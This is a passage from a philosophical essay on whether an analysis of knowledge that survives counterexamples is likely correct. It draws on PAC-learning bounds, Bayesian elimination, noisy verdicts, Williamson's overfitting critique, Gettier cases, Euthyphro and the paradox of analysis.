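Slides from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel credit Haussler (1988) with the version that covers every survivor at once, so we don't have to know which survivor to trust. With ε and δ both at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every surviving analysis gives the right result in at least 95% of cases.

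The example with ten yes-or-no features had 59,049 analyses that only list features to require or exclude. The natural logarithm of 59,049 is about 10.99, and that of 1/δ = 20 is about 3.00. Adding them and dividing by 0.05 gives 280 cases. That is a modest number for so many candidates, and doubling the candidates would add only about fourteen.

If we allow all 2^1024 possible extensions instead, the logarithm is about 709.78 and the formula gives a sample size of 14,256 cases, although there are only 1,024 kinds of case. This is more than we need. If every kind were equally likely to come up, a little over 3,000 random cases would be enough, because by then we would have seen all but about one kind in twenty. We could not manage with many fewer, since some candidate gets every seen kind right and every unseen kind wrong.

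With forty verdicts, the formula gives a 95% chance that no surviving simple list errs in more than about 35% of cases. For the set of all extensions, its limit on the error rate is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Schapire used his students to show the danger of choosing from many hypotheses. He labelled each number from 1 to 30 with a 0 or a 1 by flipping coins, asked the students to guess the labels, and then revealed the first ten. The student who did best on those got 20% of them wrong, but got 40% wrong on the next ten. Because the labels were random, the first ten gave no information about the others. With enough guessers, one of them will do well on the known cases by luck. Among 1,024 students, we would expect about one to get all ten right, and that student would still have only an even chance on each of the rest.

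### Cases that somebody chose

The guarantee depends on three assumptions that philosophers rarely meet:

- Somebody picks the cases at random and independently from one source.
- The verdicts on them are all correct.
- The set of candidates is fixed before anyone looks at the verdicts.

Proposers keep changing the set of candidates. A philosopher who considers only simple lists can use the figure of 280. But if she is willing to drop that restriction and add an unusual condition whenever a case goes against her, she has been choosing from a much larger set all along and needs to use the larger number.

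The assumption of random choice fails because refuters deliberately look for cases, such as Gettier's, that an analysis gets wrong. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the theorem works for any source of cases only because we measure the error rate on cases from the same source as the tested ones. If the tested cases come from everyday life, the theorem applies to how often a surviving analysis will be wrong in everyday life.

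That would not have helped much with JTB. Suppose one everyday belief in a thousand is a Gettier case, and JTB gets all the others right. If we tested JTB on 280 random beliefs, it would get them all right about three times in four. The theorem would still be correct, because an error rate of one in a thousand is well within the 5% we agreed to tolerate. But JTB is a claim about every possible case, and the theorem does not rule out rare exceptions.

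A deliberate search is better at finding rare exceptions than random sampling. Gettier needed only two cases against the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. If the correct analysis of knowledge were a simple list of features, verdicts on eleven well-chosen cases would identify it exactly, whereas verdicts on 280 random cases would only guarantee that the surviving analyses were roughly right.

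But when refuters choose the cases, they are not sampling from a source, so we can't say what fraction of its cases a survivor gets right. A refuter who has read about fake barns will think of fake petrol stations and fake sheep. An analysis that handles the barns will probably handle these too, so a hundred such cases may give little more evidence than one, and we can't put their number into the formula. We can only estimate how likely these refuters were to find a flaw if there was one, as in the calculation with a hundred analyses, and that is difficult because it is hard to know what they would miss.

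### Refuting every rival but one

Survival can prove an analysis correct in one situation, when we have a complete list of candidates and have refuted all the others. A doctor who knows that a patient has one of three infections can diagnose it by ruling out the other two. She needs no positive evidence for it beyond the evidence used to make the list.

How much evidence survival gives depends on whether the list of rival hypotheses is complete. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that hypotheses which make specific, risky predictions are especially good for testing. They defend comparing how well two hypotheses predict the data. Mayo replies with one of their own examples. Suppose one hypothesis is that all swans are black and the other is that 90% of swans are white. One white swan refutes the first, so the comparison favours the second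 as strongly as possible. But the white swan is almost no evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30% or 60%.

If a list of analyses may be incomplete, we can assign some probability to the correct one being missing from it. Suppose there are five known analyses, each with a probability of 0.16, which leaves 0.2 for an analysis nobody has thought of. Philosophers then refute four of the five. If an unknown correct analysis would certainly have led to the same verdicts, the survivor's probability rises to 0.16 / 0.36, or about 0.44. If the verdicts were surprising, and an unknown correct analysis had only one chance in four of leading to them, it rises to about 0.76. So van Dongen and colleagues are right that risky predictions help, but the survivor's probability would reach 1 only if an unknown correct analysis had no chance of leading to those verdicts.

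Philosophers can sometimes list every candidate analysis. A word such as "and" is truth-functional if the truth of the whole sentence depends only on whether its parts are true. Two parts can be true or false in four combinations, so a word that joins them has 2^4 = 16 possible truth-functional meanings. Suppose "if" is truth-functional. "If it is cold and wet, it is cold" is true in any weather. Both its parts are true on a cold, wet day, only the second is true on a cold, dry day, and neither is true on a warm day. So an "if" sentence must be true in all three of those combinations. It must be false when the first part is true and the second is false, as "if it is cold, it is wet" is on a cold, dry day. These four verdicts eliminate fifteen of the sixteen candidates.

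The sixteenth truth function, the only one to survive the four verdicts, implies that "if the Moon is made of cheese, Paris is in Spain" is true, because both parts are false. Many philosophers find this unacceptable and conclude that "if" is not truth-functional. If they are right, the elimination was sound, but the correct meaning was never on the list. Others accept the odd result and keep the list. The two sides disagree about whether the list was complete, which the four verdicts cannot settle.

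A list of alternatives is certain to be complete when it consists of a claim and its denial. Justified true belief either is or is not sufficient for knowledge, so if the verdict on Gettier's ten coins case is correct, he proved that it is not. That result is firm, but it rules out one analysis of knowledge without supplying another.

We can also learn something about the correct analysis by elimination. If Zagzebski's argument from her recipe works, for example, any condition that turns JTB into a correct analysis must guarantee that the belief is true. This rules out analyses without anyone having to list them, but it doesn't rule out safety or Sosa's account.

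## How mistaken verdicts distort which definition survives

The calculations in the last section assumed that nobody accepts a mistaken counterexample to a correct analysis, but in practice people misjudge cases. A mistaken verdict can eliminate a correct analysis, and can help a false one survive if the false one agrees with the verdict.

### One mistake can be enough

Suppose an analysis is correct, but in each round of testing there is a 5% chance that philosophers will accept a mistaken counterexample to it. Its probability of surviving fifty rounds is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If philosophers never reconsider a rejected analysis, they will probably lose this one for good. Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg call a method error-fragile if a single mistake can do this much damage.

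We can add such mistakes to the example of a hundred analyses, ten of them correct. Suppose that each round refutes a given false analysis with a probability of 10% and a correct one with a probability of 5%. After fifty rounds, we would expect, on average, about 0.8 correct analyses and 0.5 false ones to remain. A survivor is then correct with a probability of about 0.62, so survival is still good evidence. But fifty rounds also refute about nine of the ten correct analyses. Because they refute nearly everything, refutation is hardly any evidence against an analysis, and lowers the probability that it is correct only from 0.1 to about 0.09.

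Williamson also points out that even if each verdict is probably correct, a large collection of them almost certainly contains an error, and epistemologists have collected scores of thought experiments. Suppose that forty verdicts each have a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all forty are correct is only about 13%. If even one is mistaken, the correct analysis conflicts with it and is eliminated. In the example with ten yes-or-no features, 2^984 extensions fit any forty verdicts on different kinds of case, and there is an 87% chance that all of those extensions are wrong.

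Efficient searches are also vulnerable to mistaken verdicts. Eleven well-chosen verdicts were enough to identify a simple list of features, but all eleven have to be right. If each has a 95% chance of being right, the method finds the correct list only 57% of the time. Taking the majority view of three independent judges on each case would raise this to about 92%.

Williamson notes that philosophers generally accept a verdict on a thought experiment only if most of those whose work it affects find it persuasive for themselves. This filters out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone makes.

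### Mistakes that everyone makes

Williamson (2023) argues in *Heuristics* that many verdicts in philosophy come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are reliable enough to be useful but sometimes go wrong. An everyday example is sniffing food to see whether it is still good to eat. People often use heuristics without knowing it, and some are probably common to all humans.

One of his examples is the rule that small changes don't matter. Mary was in London when a man whistled at her. She took a step towards him and slapped him. If someone asks where she was when she slapped him, we say London, although a single step can occasionally take someone out of London. We could hardly manage without this rule, since we can't keep rechecking everything we know. But it misleads us about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make someone bald. If it never did, a man who started with 100,000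 hairs and lost them one at a time would still not be bald when he had none.

These verdicts cannot all be true, so any definition of "bald", even a correct one, will conflict with some of them and seem to have counterexamples. Williamson calls such cases "fool's counterexamples", by analogy with fool's gold. Reconsidering them doesn't help if we use the same heuristic again.

Something similar seems to happen with knowledge. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, lists four claims that seem true to many people:

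1. Two people with the same evidence know the same things.
2. We know a lot about the world around us.
3. Some victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do, but few true beliefs about the world around them.
4. Whatever someone knows is true.

The first three claims imply that the victims know a lot about the world around them. The fourth implies that what they know is true, but they have few true beliefs about that world. So at least one of the claims is false, however obvious it seems. Philosophers usually test analyses on particular cases rather than on general principles like these, but the conflict shows that our judgements about knowledge contain at least one mistake that isn't just carelessness.

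### Fitting a curve to bad measurements

Williamson thinks that philosophers have handled such mistakes badly, and he explains why by comparing them with scientists who fit a curve to measurements. His argument became the second chapter of his 2024 book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*. If we have n measurements of a quantity y at different values of x, we can always find a polynomial

y = a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … + aₙ

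that passes exactly through all of them, by choosing the n numbers a₁ to aₙ. Scientists call such adjustable numbers parameters, and they say that a model with n independent parameters has n degrees of freedom.

Suppose that the true law is y = x. We measure y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and get 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, so the third measurement is wrong. The polynomial through all five points is

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5)/4.

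The polynomial fits the data perfectly, but it predicts that y is 16 when x is 6 and 52 when x is 7. Then we measure y at x = 6 and get the correct value, 6. A new polynomial passes through all six points, but it predicts that y is −8 when x is 7. One bad measurement made the predictions first far too high and then far too low, and adding a correct measurement did not fix the problem.

The straight line that best fits the first five points by least squares is y = x + 0.2. It predicts 6.2 and 7.2 for the next two values, which is nearly right. It misses the third point by 0.8 and each of the other four by 0.2, so the bad measurement stands out. The polynomial fits the bad measurement as well as the good ones, so it doesn't show which measurement is bad.

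Overfitting means complicating a theory to match data that include errors, so that it does worse on new cases. Scientists guard against it by preferring models with few parameters, even if the fit is looser. Williamson argues that philosophers did the opposite. If a counterexample showed that an analysis was too broad, they added an "and". If it showed that an analysis was too narrow, they added an "or". Soon there were analyses with "or" inside "and" inside "or". He compares this to astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition, who added another small circle to a planet's path whenever it turned up in the wrong place. Robert Shope's book *The Analysis of Knowledge* (1983) records the result for knowledge, and Williamson says that anyone who leafs through it can see the analyses getting more complicated over about a decade. (Language models also lengthen their definitions when they repair them, as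 a later section describes.)

Suppose Henry knows that he is looking at a barn, although the district is full of fakes, but philosophers mistakenly agree that he doesn't. A defender of Sosa's account, on which knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's skill, would have to add a condition, perhaps that there are no convincing fakes nearby. But a grocer who has just bitten into an apple knows that it is an apple, even if there are wax apples on the next shelf, so the defender adds "or S has examined the thing closely". Henry's passenger has only seen the barn from the car, but she also knows that it is a barn, because a local farmer has told her which one is real. The defender then has to add another "or" clause. Both "or" clauses respond to correct verdicts, but neither would be needed without the first mistake.

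Complicating a theory can also make it less useful. Greco gives an example in *Biting Bullets*, a largely sympathetic blog post about Williamson's book. Economists and philosophers often represent a person's beliefs by the set of possibilities that she hasn't ruled out. Someone rolls a fair die behind a screen and tells her that it landed on a prime number. The model leaves 2, 3 and 5, each with a probability of one third, and we can work out from this which bets she should now accept. It cannot represent a person who isn't sure whether 4 is prime, although such people exist. We could add possibilities in which 4 is prime, but then the model would no longer determine how learning that the number is prime affects her bets, and we would have to specify each reaction by hand.

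Complicating a theory is sometimes justified. Williamson's example is Saul Kripke's work on "possibly" and "necessarily" around 1960. Whether "possibly P" is true does not depend only on whether P is true, so the existing models could not handle it. Kripke added a parameter for possible worlds, which turned out to be useful in logic, linguistics, computer science and economics. A condition added to a definition of knowledge to handle the fake barn case usually explains only that case.

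### Noisier verdicts favour simpler theories

In a 2002 paper on ethics, the economist Robin Hanson argued that the larger we expect the errors in our data to be, the more we should prefer the simpler of two curves. Large errors scatter the points, so a dip in the data is less likely to reflect a dip in the real curve. Weinberg applies this to verdicts in general and sums it up as "more noise means simpler curves".

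Suppose we start by thinking a short analysis is a hundred times as probable as a longer rival because it is simpler. They disagree about several cases, and the accepted verdict always favours the longer one. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being mistaken, each case multiplies the odds in favour of the longer analysis by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Two cases are enough to put it ahead, since 19 × 19 = 361. If the chance of a mistake is 30%, each case multiplies the odds by only about 2.3, and it takes six cases to put the longer analysis ahead.

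The result changes if the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some heuristic makes people deny knowledge in all these cases, whether or not the characters have it. Then the verdicts have a probability of at least 0.05 if the short analysis is true, so however many similar cases philosophers invent, together they can favour the longer analysis by at most 20 to 1. The short analysis remains at least five times as probable as the longer one.

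To assess the justified true belief (JTB) analysis of knowledge, we need to know how likely verdicts on Gettier cases are to be mistaken and how much initial credibility the analysis deserves for being simple.

Weinberg has collected evidence about the first. Experiments on members of the public usually find that they attribute knowledge less often in Gettier cases than in ordinary ones, but the size of the effect varies a lot:

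- Starmans and Friedman found it when the person's evidence had been bad all along, but not when the evidence was good at first and circumstances then changed without the person noticing.
- Powell and colleagues had people read a story in which a detective "thought" that a suspect was guilty. In one version, he had a justified true belief of the Gettier kind. Nearly half of the readers later misremembered the text as saying that he "knew".
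- Machery and colleagues found that people are less inclined to deny knowledge in a Gettier case if they have just read about a justified false belief.
- Turri and colleagues found that people attribute knowledge fairly often if someone swaps a person's pen for a nearly identical one without his noticing, and much less often if what makes the belief true is very different from what the person had in mind.

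A theory of knowledge should not depend on which story someone reads first. Weinberg adds that Gettier cases are rare in ordinary life. When we judge whether people know things, we usually consider whether they are trustworthy, and we seldom know exactly how they reached their conclusions. We have therefore had little practice judging such cases.

It is very rare for even a small majority to say that the person in a Gettier case knows. In 2001, Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported signs that people from different cultures judge these cases differently, but later studies failed to reproduce the result. Williamson cites a more recent trend in such research, in which philosophers' verdicts on most thought experiments match other people's fairly well.

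The variation also does not tell us how often the verdicts are wrong, which we need for the calculation. If 70% of people deny that Smith knows about the ten coins in one experiment and 90% do in another, the usual verdict could still be correct. Similarly, jurors may be unsure, or swayed by the order of the witnesses, even when the defendant is guilty.

### Whether to bring back justified true belief

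Weatherson has gone furthest in defending JTB against Gettier, though he only calls it possible, and perhaps not likely, that we should keep the analysis and reject the verdicts about Gettier's cases. He notes that moral philosophers treat counterexamples quite differently from epistemologists. Utilitarianism says that we should always do what would produce the most happiness. This often seems wrong, for instance when it would mean punishing an innocent person, but few people regard that as an immediate refutation of the theory. Most epistemologists, however, think that Gettier refuted JTB in three pages.

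Weatherson thinks the moral philosophers have the better method. He proposes judging a theory by four tests:

1. It should have few counterexamples, and preferably only weak or far-fetched ones.
2. It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
3. It should pick out a theoretically significant concept and analyse it in significant terms.
4. It should be simple.

JTB does badly on the first test, but he thinks that it may do better than its rivals on the other three.

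Weatherson argues that "know" could mean having a justified true belief even if everyone refuses to say that Smith knows. He relies on a theory of meaning from David Lewis, on which a word refers to whichever property best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. A natural property is, roughly, one that marks a real similarity between things, as green does and grue doesn't. People who once called whales fish were wrong about whales, rather than using "fish" correctly in a language of their own, because the natural group nearest to their use of the word doesn't include whales. Similarly, we may be wrong about Smith if justified true belief is the only fairly natural property near our use of "know". Weatherson takes the long failure to find a better analysis as a sign that there is no other natural property nearby.

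Weatherson attributes to Peter Klein the objection that justified true belief is not very natural either. Sometimes a belief is justified and true because its justification is connected to the truth, and sometimes, as with the ten coins, it is a coincidence. Klein suggests that justified true belief lumps together two kinds of belief that have little to do with each other. Weatherson finds this fairly convincing. Klein also uses the counterexample differently, to question whether the analysis picks out a single kind of thing, and not just whether Smith knows.

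Weinberg and Stephen Crowley raised another possibility, that knowledge is more natural than any combination of conditions. Weatherson doubts that knowledge is a basic feature of the universe, like electric charge, because whether someone knows something always depends on other facts. But he accepts that a property can be natural because of how it relates to other natural properties, even if it isn't made up of them. Williamson, for example, has proposed that knowledge is the most general mental state that guarantees truth. So even if Lewis's theory of meaning is right, "know" may refer to something other than justified true belief.

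Weinberg does not rely on naturalness because he sees no way to measure it. He concludes from the noisy verdicts that we should neither accept nor dismiss the justified true belief analysis of knowledge until we have better methods for balancing simplicity against fit.

Williamson might seem a natural ally, since he thinks that heuristics mislead philosophers and that they should put more weight on simplicity. He nevertheless rejects JTB. Anyone could say of any failed theory that a faulty heuristic produced the counterexamples, so he asks a defender of JTB to do four things:

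1. Say what the heuristic is.
2. Give independent evidence that people use it.
3. Show how it leads them to deny knowledge in Gettier cases.
4. Explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief, and not to some relation closer to the heuristic, which would make the verdicts true.

Williamson knows of no promising attempt to meet any of these demands. Weinberg's point that Gettier cases are unfamiliar does not meet the third, because unfamiliarity would explain why verdicts are erratic but not why they lean towards denying knowledge. Jennifer Nagel raised a related objection to Weinberg, that if the cases are so rare, it is striking that people respond to them at all, which suggests an inborn sensitivity. Weinberg replied that people may have such a sensitivity, but that it may be a more general reaction that gets mixed in with how they judge knowledge rather than part of it. That is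 possible, but Williamson wants independent evidence for claims of this kind.

Williamson also argues that JTB was never a simple and elegant theory. We explain what young children and animals do by what they know. A dog can know where its owner is, for example, but it seems out of place to ask whether the dog's belief is justified. Knowledge therefore seems to be a more basic idea than justified belief.

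A second argument is aimed at philosophers who think that justification depends only on what is going on in a person's mind. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same visual experiences and both come to believe, truly, that there is a cup on the table. Anna's eyesight is reliable, while Ben's is unreliable but happens to be accurate this time. Anna knows there is a cup, so according to JTB her belief is justified. Ben's mind is in the same state, so his belief is justified too. Since it is also true, JTB implies that he knows, but these philosophers generally accept that knowledge through the senses requires reliable senses. They have to give up either JTB or one of the views that made it attractive to them.

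Williamson's third argument relies on a simple model rather than a verdict about a case. In the model, anyone who is justified in believing a proposition is justified in believing, and does believe, whatever follows from it. If Smith has a justified but false belief that Jones owns a Ford, and Brown is in Barcelona, then "Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona" is true because of Brown. Smith is justified in believing it because of his belief about the Ford, so JTB implies that he knows it. The same is true if we replace the claim about Brown with any other truth, however obscure. In these models, the propositions someone knows according to JTB are exactly those that join a truth and something she justifiably believes with an "or". (This includes anything she knows in the ordinary way, because we can join it to itself.) Real people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs,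 and Williamson concedes that the assumption may be unrealistic. But he thinks that an analysis this awkward in simple conditions is unlikely to do better in complicated ones.

The second argument depends on a judgement that Ben doesn't know, so a determined defender of JTB could reject it along with the judgement about Smith. The third is harder to avoid, and it supports Klein's suspicion that JTB joins things that do not belong together. JTB seems to have at most a small initial advantage, and nobody has given a good reason to think that the verdicts against it share a mistake.

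### Whether there is a correct analysis to lose

Williamson conjectures that words like "know", "cause" and "free" have no correct analyses of the kind philosophers were looking for, which would state necessary and sufficient conditions in more basic terms. If he is right, philosophers have not rejected any correct analyses of this kind, even if mistaken verdicts can eliminate them, and there is no such analysis of knowledge to be found in Shope's book.

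He gives several reasons. Analysis has to stop at concepts we cannot break down further, and "know" might be one of them. Bertrand Russell expected analyses because he believed that everything we understand must be made up of things we are directly acquainted with, but later philosophers kept looking for them without any such theory. Ordinary speakers use "know" quickly and easily, whereas working out whether one of the later analyses applies to a case is more like applying a complicated law, so it would be very surprising if speakers had been following the analysis all along. Finally, the successive analyses have not been getting closer to anything.

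The last reason is weaker than it looks. As the polynomials show, a few mistaken verdicts can keep theorists moving from one failed proposal to another even when the true law is as simple as y = x. We would expect a lack of convergence if there is no analysis to find, but also if there is one and philosophers insist on fitting every verdict. The argument from ordinary speakers works against analyses of how people think about knowledge, but it has less force against analyses of what knowledge is, just as chemists can say what water is without claiming that everyone who uses the word has hydrogen in mind. Williamson recognises that many philosophers now see their project this way, and against them he relies mainly on the record of failed proposals.

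Weatherson gives some reason for more optimism. Some words, such as "game", may cover things that resemble one another in various ways without sharing any one feature. For such words, it should be easy to find genuine instances that lack some condition in a proposed analysis, as it is with games. But nearly all the counterexamples to analyses of knowledge describe people who meet the conditions without knowing. Weatherson, following William Ramsey, takes this as evidence that "know" is not such a word.

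### Patterns that are not noise

The comparison with curve-fitting is most convincing when the errors are random. If the true relation were y = x but we measured every value of y one unit too high, the line y = x + 1 would fit our data perfectly, and preferring simple curves would not reveal the mistake. The errors that Williamson attributes to heuristics are also systematic, because the same rule of thumb leads everyone to make the same mistake. Preferring simple theories can reveal these errors only if they are confined to a few unusual cases.

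A linguist could add that if speakers in many countries consistently refuse to say "Smith knows", that is how they use the word, and their use is a large part of what gives it its meaning. Dismissing the pattern as noise because a simple theory fails to predict it would be like a grammarian dismissing irregular verbs as mistakes. Weatherson would reply that meaning depends on naturalness as well as use. The two sides disagree about how much weight each should get.

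Williamson expects semanticists to object that the meanings of ordinary words may simply be complicated. He answers that a scientist in any field could defend an overfitted model in the same way. He is surely right that this defence is too easy without evidence. But it is equally easy to dismiss any awkward pattern as the result of a heuristic, which is why his four demands matter. He should apply these demands to his own theories too. For some of those theories, such as his simple account of "if", he has tried to identify the heuristic responsible for the apparent counterexamples.

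Weinberg suggests a way to take the pattern seriously without building it into an analysis of knowledge. Most people notice that something is wrong with Smith's belief, perhaps that it is lucky or could easily have been false. These are defects in a belief whether or not they prevent it from being knowledge. Philosophers could study such defects separately, as William Alston proposed for justification, instead of trying to fit them into one definition.

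### Counting the parts of a theory

Anyone who wants to trade fit for simplicity needs some way to measure both. Statisticians have formulas for this, and one of the best known is Akaike's information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability of the data according to the model, with its parameters set as favourably as possible. The model with the lowest score wins. Adding a parameter therefore pays only if it makes the data more than e ≈ 2.7 times as probable.

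Weinberg thinks philosophers are nowhere near being able to use such formulas. To apply this one to JTB, we would need to know what proportion of an agreed set of cases the analysis gets wrong. That proportion might be tiny if we include the enormous number of ordinary cases on which JTB agrees with its more complicated rivals, or large if we count only the cases philosophers discuss. We would also have to count parameters. JTB has three conditions, but spelling out "justified" may take a long theory of its own.

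Even in science, counting parameters is only a rough guide. Williamson mentions a result by Georg Cantor that implies a single number can encode any list of numbers, so we could rewrite a model with a hundred parameters with just one. A wave with three parameters can also pass through all sorts of points if it goes up and down fast enough. A cubic curve has four parameters, but scientists would normally prefer it for data that show no sign of a wave. Williamson concludes that the number of parameters is itself a useful heuristic, and that it takes experience to recognise when a theory has become too flexible.

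The difficulty came up again in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, where Fine (2026) defends his theory of meaning against the charge of overfitting. The theory explains a sentence's meaning by the states of the world that make it true and those that make it false. Williamson complained that treating these separately adds a degree of freedom, since what would make a sentence true normally settles what would make it false. Fine answers that we can derive one from the other using a relation of exclusion between states, as a patch's being red excludes its being green. He regards this relation as a constant, like the speed of light, which theorists can't adjust to suit their data. He adds that Williamson's preferred theory relies on a set of all possible worlds, which we could equally well call a parameter.

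Williamson responds in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that when a quantity is fixed but unknown, as the speed of light was in the Stone Age, theorists can still choose whichever value suits them. For example, physicists could explain away one awkward result after another by supposing that space has yet more tiny dimensions, even though the real number is fixed. He adds that overfitting comes in degrees and that Fine's theory is nowhere near the worst case.

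If we settle what "justified" means before looking at the cases, the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief (JTB) makes definite predictions. If a defender of JTB can decide after hearing each story whether the belief in it was justified, the word becomes a parameter she can reset every time, and the analysis will survive any case. Both versions have the same three conditions, so counting conditions would not distinguish them.

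Modern AI systems also seem to contradict the advice to keep models simple, since they have enormous numbers of parameters and still predict new data well. Williamson replies that developers train these systems on vast amounts of mostly accurate data and judge them by their predictions, not by whether they help anyone understand the subject. He allows that a system trained on people's verdicts about thought experiments might learn to give human-like verdicts on new ones. But it would probably reproduce any mistakes that people share, and nobody could tell from its answers which verdicts were true.

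Justified true belief may not even be the simplest account worth considering. Crispin Sartwell argued in 1991 that knowledge is merely true belief, which drops the justification condition. His account implies that William knew the coin would land tails. Most people would call that a far worse mistake than any of JTB's verdicts about Smith, but Weinberg points out that philosophers have no rigorous way to show that the extra condition justifies the added complexity.

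## What a surviving definition can leave unexplained

Suppose philosophers judge every case correctly and find an analysis with exactly the right extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats having the right extension as the least we should ask of an analysis of knowledge. Someone could learn such an analysis and still not understand why things fall under the concept, or why anybody needs it.

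### Whether piety or love comes first

The classic example is in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates, who is charged with impiety, meets Euthyphro outside the court. Euthyphro has come to prosecute his own father, who tied up a labourer for killing a slave and left him in a ditch, where he died. Euthyphro is sure the prosecution is pious, so Socrates asks him what piety is.

Euthyphro first gives his prosecution of his father as an example of piety. Socrates wants to know what makes all pious acts pious, so that he will have a standard for judging other acts. Euthyphro then proposes that pious acts are those dear to the gods. Socrates replies that the gods quarrel about right and wrong, so one god may love what another hates, and the same act would be both pious and impious. They repair the definition to say that an act is pious if all the gods love it.

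Socrates does not look for an act that the new definition gets wrong. He asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro chooses the first answer, and Socrates argues from it as follows:

1. The gods love pious acts because those acts are pious.
2. An act is god-loved because the gods love it, just as a load is a carried thing because somebody carries it.
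3. If being pious and being god-loved were the same, we could replace one with the other. By step 1, the gods would then love acts because those acts are god-loved, which gets step 2 backwards.
4. So being pious and being god-loved are different, even if exactly the same acts are both.

Euthyphro, he concludes, has offered "an attribute only, and not the essence" of piety.

A believer could reject step 1 and say that acts are pious because the gods love them. Then the gods cannot love an act for its piety, and it becomes hard to see why they love honesty and not cruelty. But if the gods necessarily love all the pious acts and no others, this believer and one who accepts step 1 agree about every possible case, so neither can use a counterexample against the other.

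The definitions of a triangle by its sides and by its angles are in the same position, but perhaps neither comes first, and few people care whether one does. The order seems clearer in an example from Kit Fine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) discusses. Necessarily, Socrates exists if and only if the set whose only member is Socrates exists. But the set seems to exist because Socrates does, not the other way round.

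### Whether "because" tracks anything

In *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism*, Fine and Williamson (2026) argue over whether two descriptions that fit the same things in every possible world can pick out different properties. Williamson thinks they cannot. If he is right, and all and only pious acts are necessarily god-loved, then being pious and being god-loved are the same property, so neither can explain the other.

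Williamson's argument uses "furze" and "gorse", two names for the same prickly shrub. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds true. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds false, although it only replaces "gorse" with its synonym. Williamson infers that we judge "A because B" by asking whether B would be a helpful answer to "Why A?", and what is helpful depends on what the listener already understands. In another of his examples, closer to philosophical analysis, it sounds better to say that Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox than the reverse, presumably because "female fox" is more familiar. A definition of knowledge might likewise seem to explain knowledge only because its terms are more familiar.

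Fine replies that we can often remove the influence of the words. If we ask whether the plant that people call furze is as prickly as the plant that people call gorse because they are identical, the answer no longer seems to be yes. But however we refer to the proposition that it is raining, it still seems true because it is raining, and not the reverse.

Socrates' question also seems to be about more than words, because we can ask why the gods love what they love. Suppose they love an act because it repays a kindness. That may also be why the act is pious. Williamson could accept this explanation, since repaying a kindness is not necessarily equivalent to being pious. Keeping an oath, for example, is also pious. So even philosophers who think that necessarily equivalent properties are identical can ask why a particular act is pious, and "because all the gods love it" is a poor answer if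 the gods' reason for loving it is a better one.

The dispute affects whether two surviving definitions are rivals. According to *A Hyperintensional Account of Metaphysical Equivalence*, if two theories use different sentences to describe the same features of any world, their defenders agree, whether or not they realise it. But two theories might make the same predictions in every possible world while different properties make them true. Defenders of two such definitions would disagree, but no counterexample could refute only one of the definitions.

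### The paradox of analysis

If the analysis "To be a brother is to be a male sibling" is correct, "brother" and "male sibling" seem to mean the same thing. We can then replace one with the other and get "To be a brother is to be a brother", which is uninformative. If the two expressions do not mean the same thing, the analysis seems to be false. So every analysis appears to be either trivial or false, a problem philosophers call the paradox of analysis.

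*Moore and the Paradox of Analysis* (2009) reports that G. E. Moore admitted in 1942 that he could not solve the paradox. He suggested that both statements about brothers must in some sense be about the words as well as the concept, but he did not develop the idea.

One possible explanation of how an analysis can tell people something new about a word they already know is that people can follow a rule without being able to state it. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but most of them would learn something from a book that set out the order of adjectives. Another possible explanation is that an analysis is about what a thing is, like the chemists' account of water.

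An analysis can have the right extension without being informative. "S knows P if and only if S knows P" has exactly the right extension and will survive every counterexample anyone proposes. A good analysis has to do something else, such as breaking knowledge down into parts that we can understand separately.

### A definition that no Gettier case can refute

A philosopher could disguise "S knows P if and only if S knows P" as a solution to Gettier's problem. The disguised version would survive every case made with Zagzebski's recipe, which starts with a justified belief that is false through bad luck, then adds good luck that makes it true without affecting how well justified it is. Zagzebski argues in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994) that a refuter can always find a suitable false belief unless justification guarantees truth. The belief must also be false because of luck.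 If some feature of the situation systematically explained the error, philosophers could account for that feature in the definition, and the conditions would then guarantee truth.

In one of Zagzebski's cases, Dr Jones has a patient with all the symptoms of virus X and very high levels of antibodies against it. No other known virus fits the symptoms, and all her evidence is true. She concludes that he has virus X. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and his unusual body chemistry has kept the antibodies high since an old infection. Her belief is justified but false. Suppose that he has also caught virus X, so recently that it has not yet affected his symptoms or his antibodies. Her belief is then true, and she has not inferred it from anything false, but she doesn't know that he has virus X.

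Zagzebski sees three ways to respond to Gettier cases. We could require justification to guarantee truth, but few philosophers accept this, and it would make the truth condition redundant. We could loosen the connection between justification and truth so much that luck no longer matters, and accept Gettier cases as knowledge. Or we could accept that a definition will always need a clause about luck.

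The simplest clause would exclude Gettier cases by name. S knows P if and only if S has a justified true belief that P and S's case is not a Gettier case. This gives the right result for the ten coins, the robot dog, Dr Jones and every other case that the recipe can produce. But suppose that by a Gettier case we mean one in which someone has a justified true belief without knowledge. Write J for "S has a justified true belief that P" and K for "S knows P". The definition requires

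J and not (J and not K),

which is logically equivalent to "J and K". If everyone who knows something has a justified true belief in it, "J and K" is equivalent to K. The definition has told us that people know what they know. Only a case of knowledge without justified true belief, as Radford took his quiz contestant to be, could refute it.

The definition is also an exception to Zagzebski's recipe. Its extra condition does not guarantee truth, because a false belief is never a Gettier case and so can meet the condition. But adding the good luck turns the case into a Gettier case, which no longer meets the condition. The recipe works only if the good luck leaves every condition except truth unchanged.

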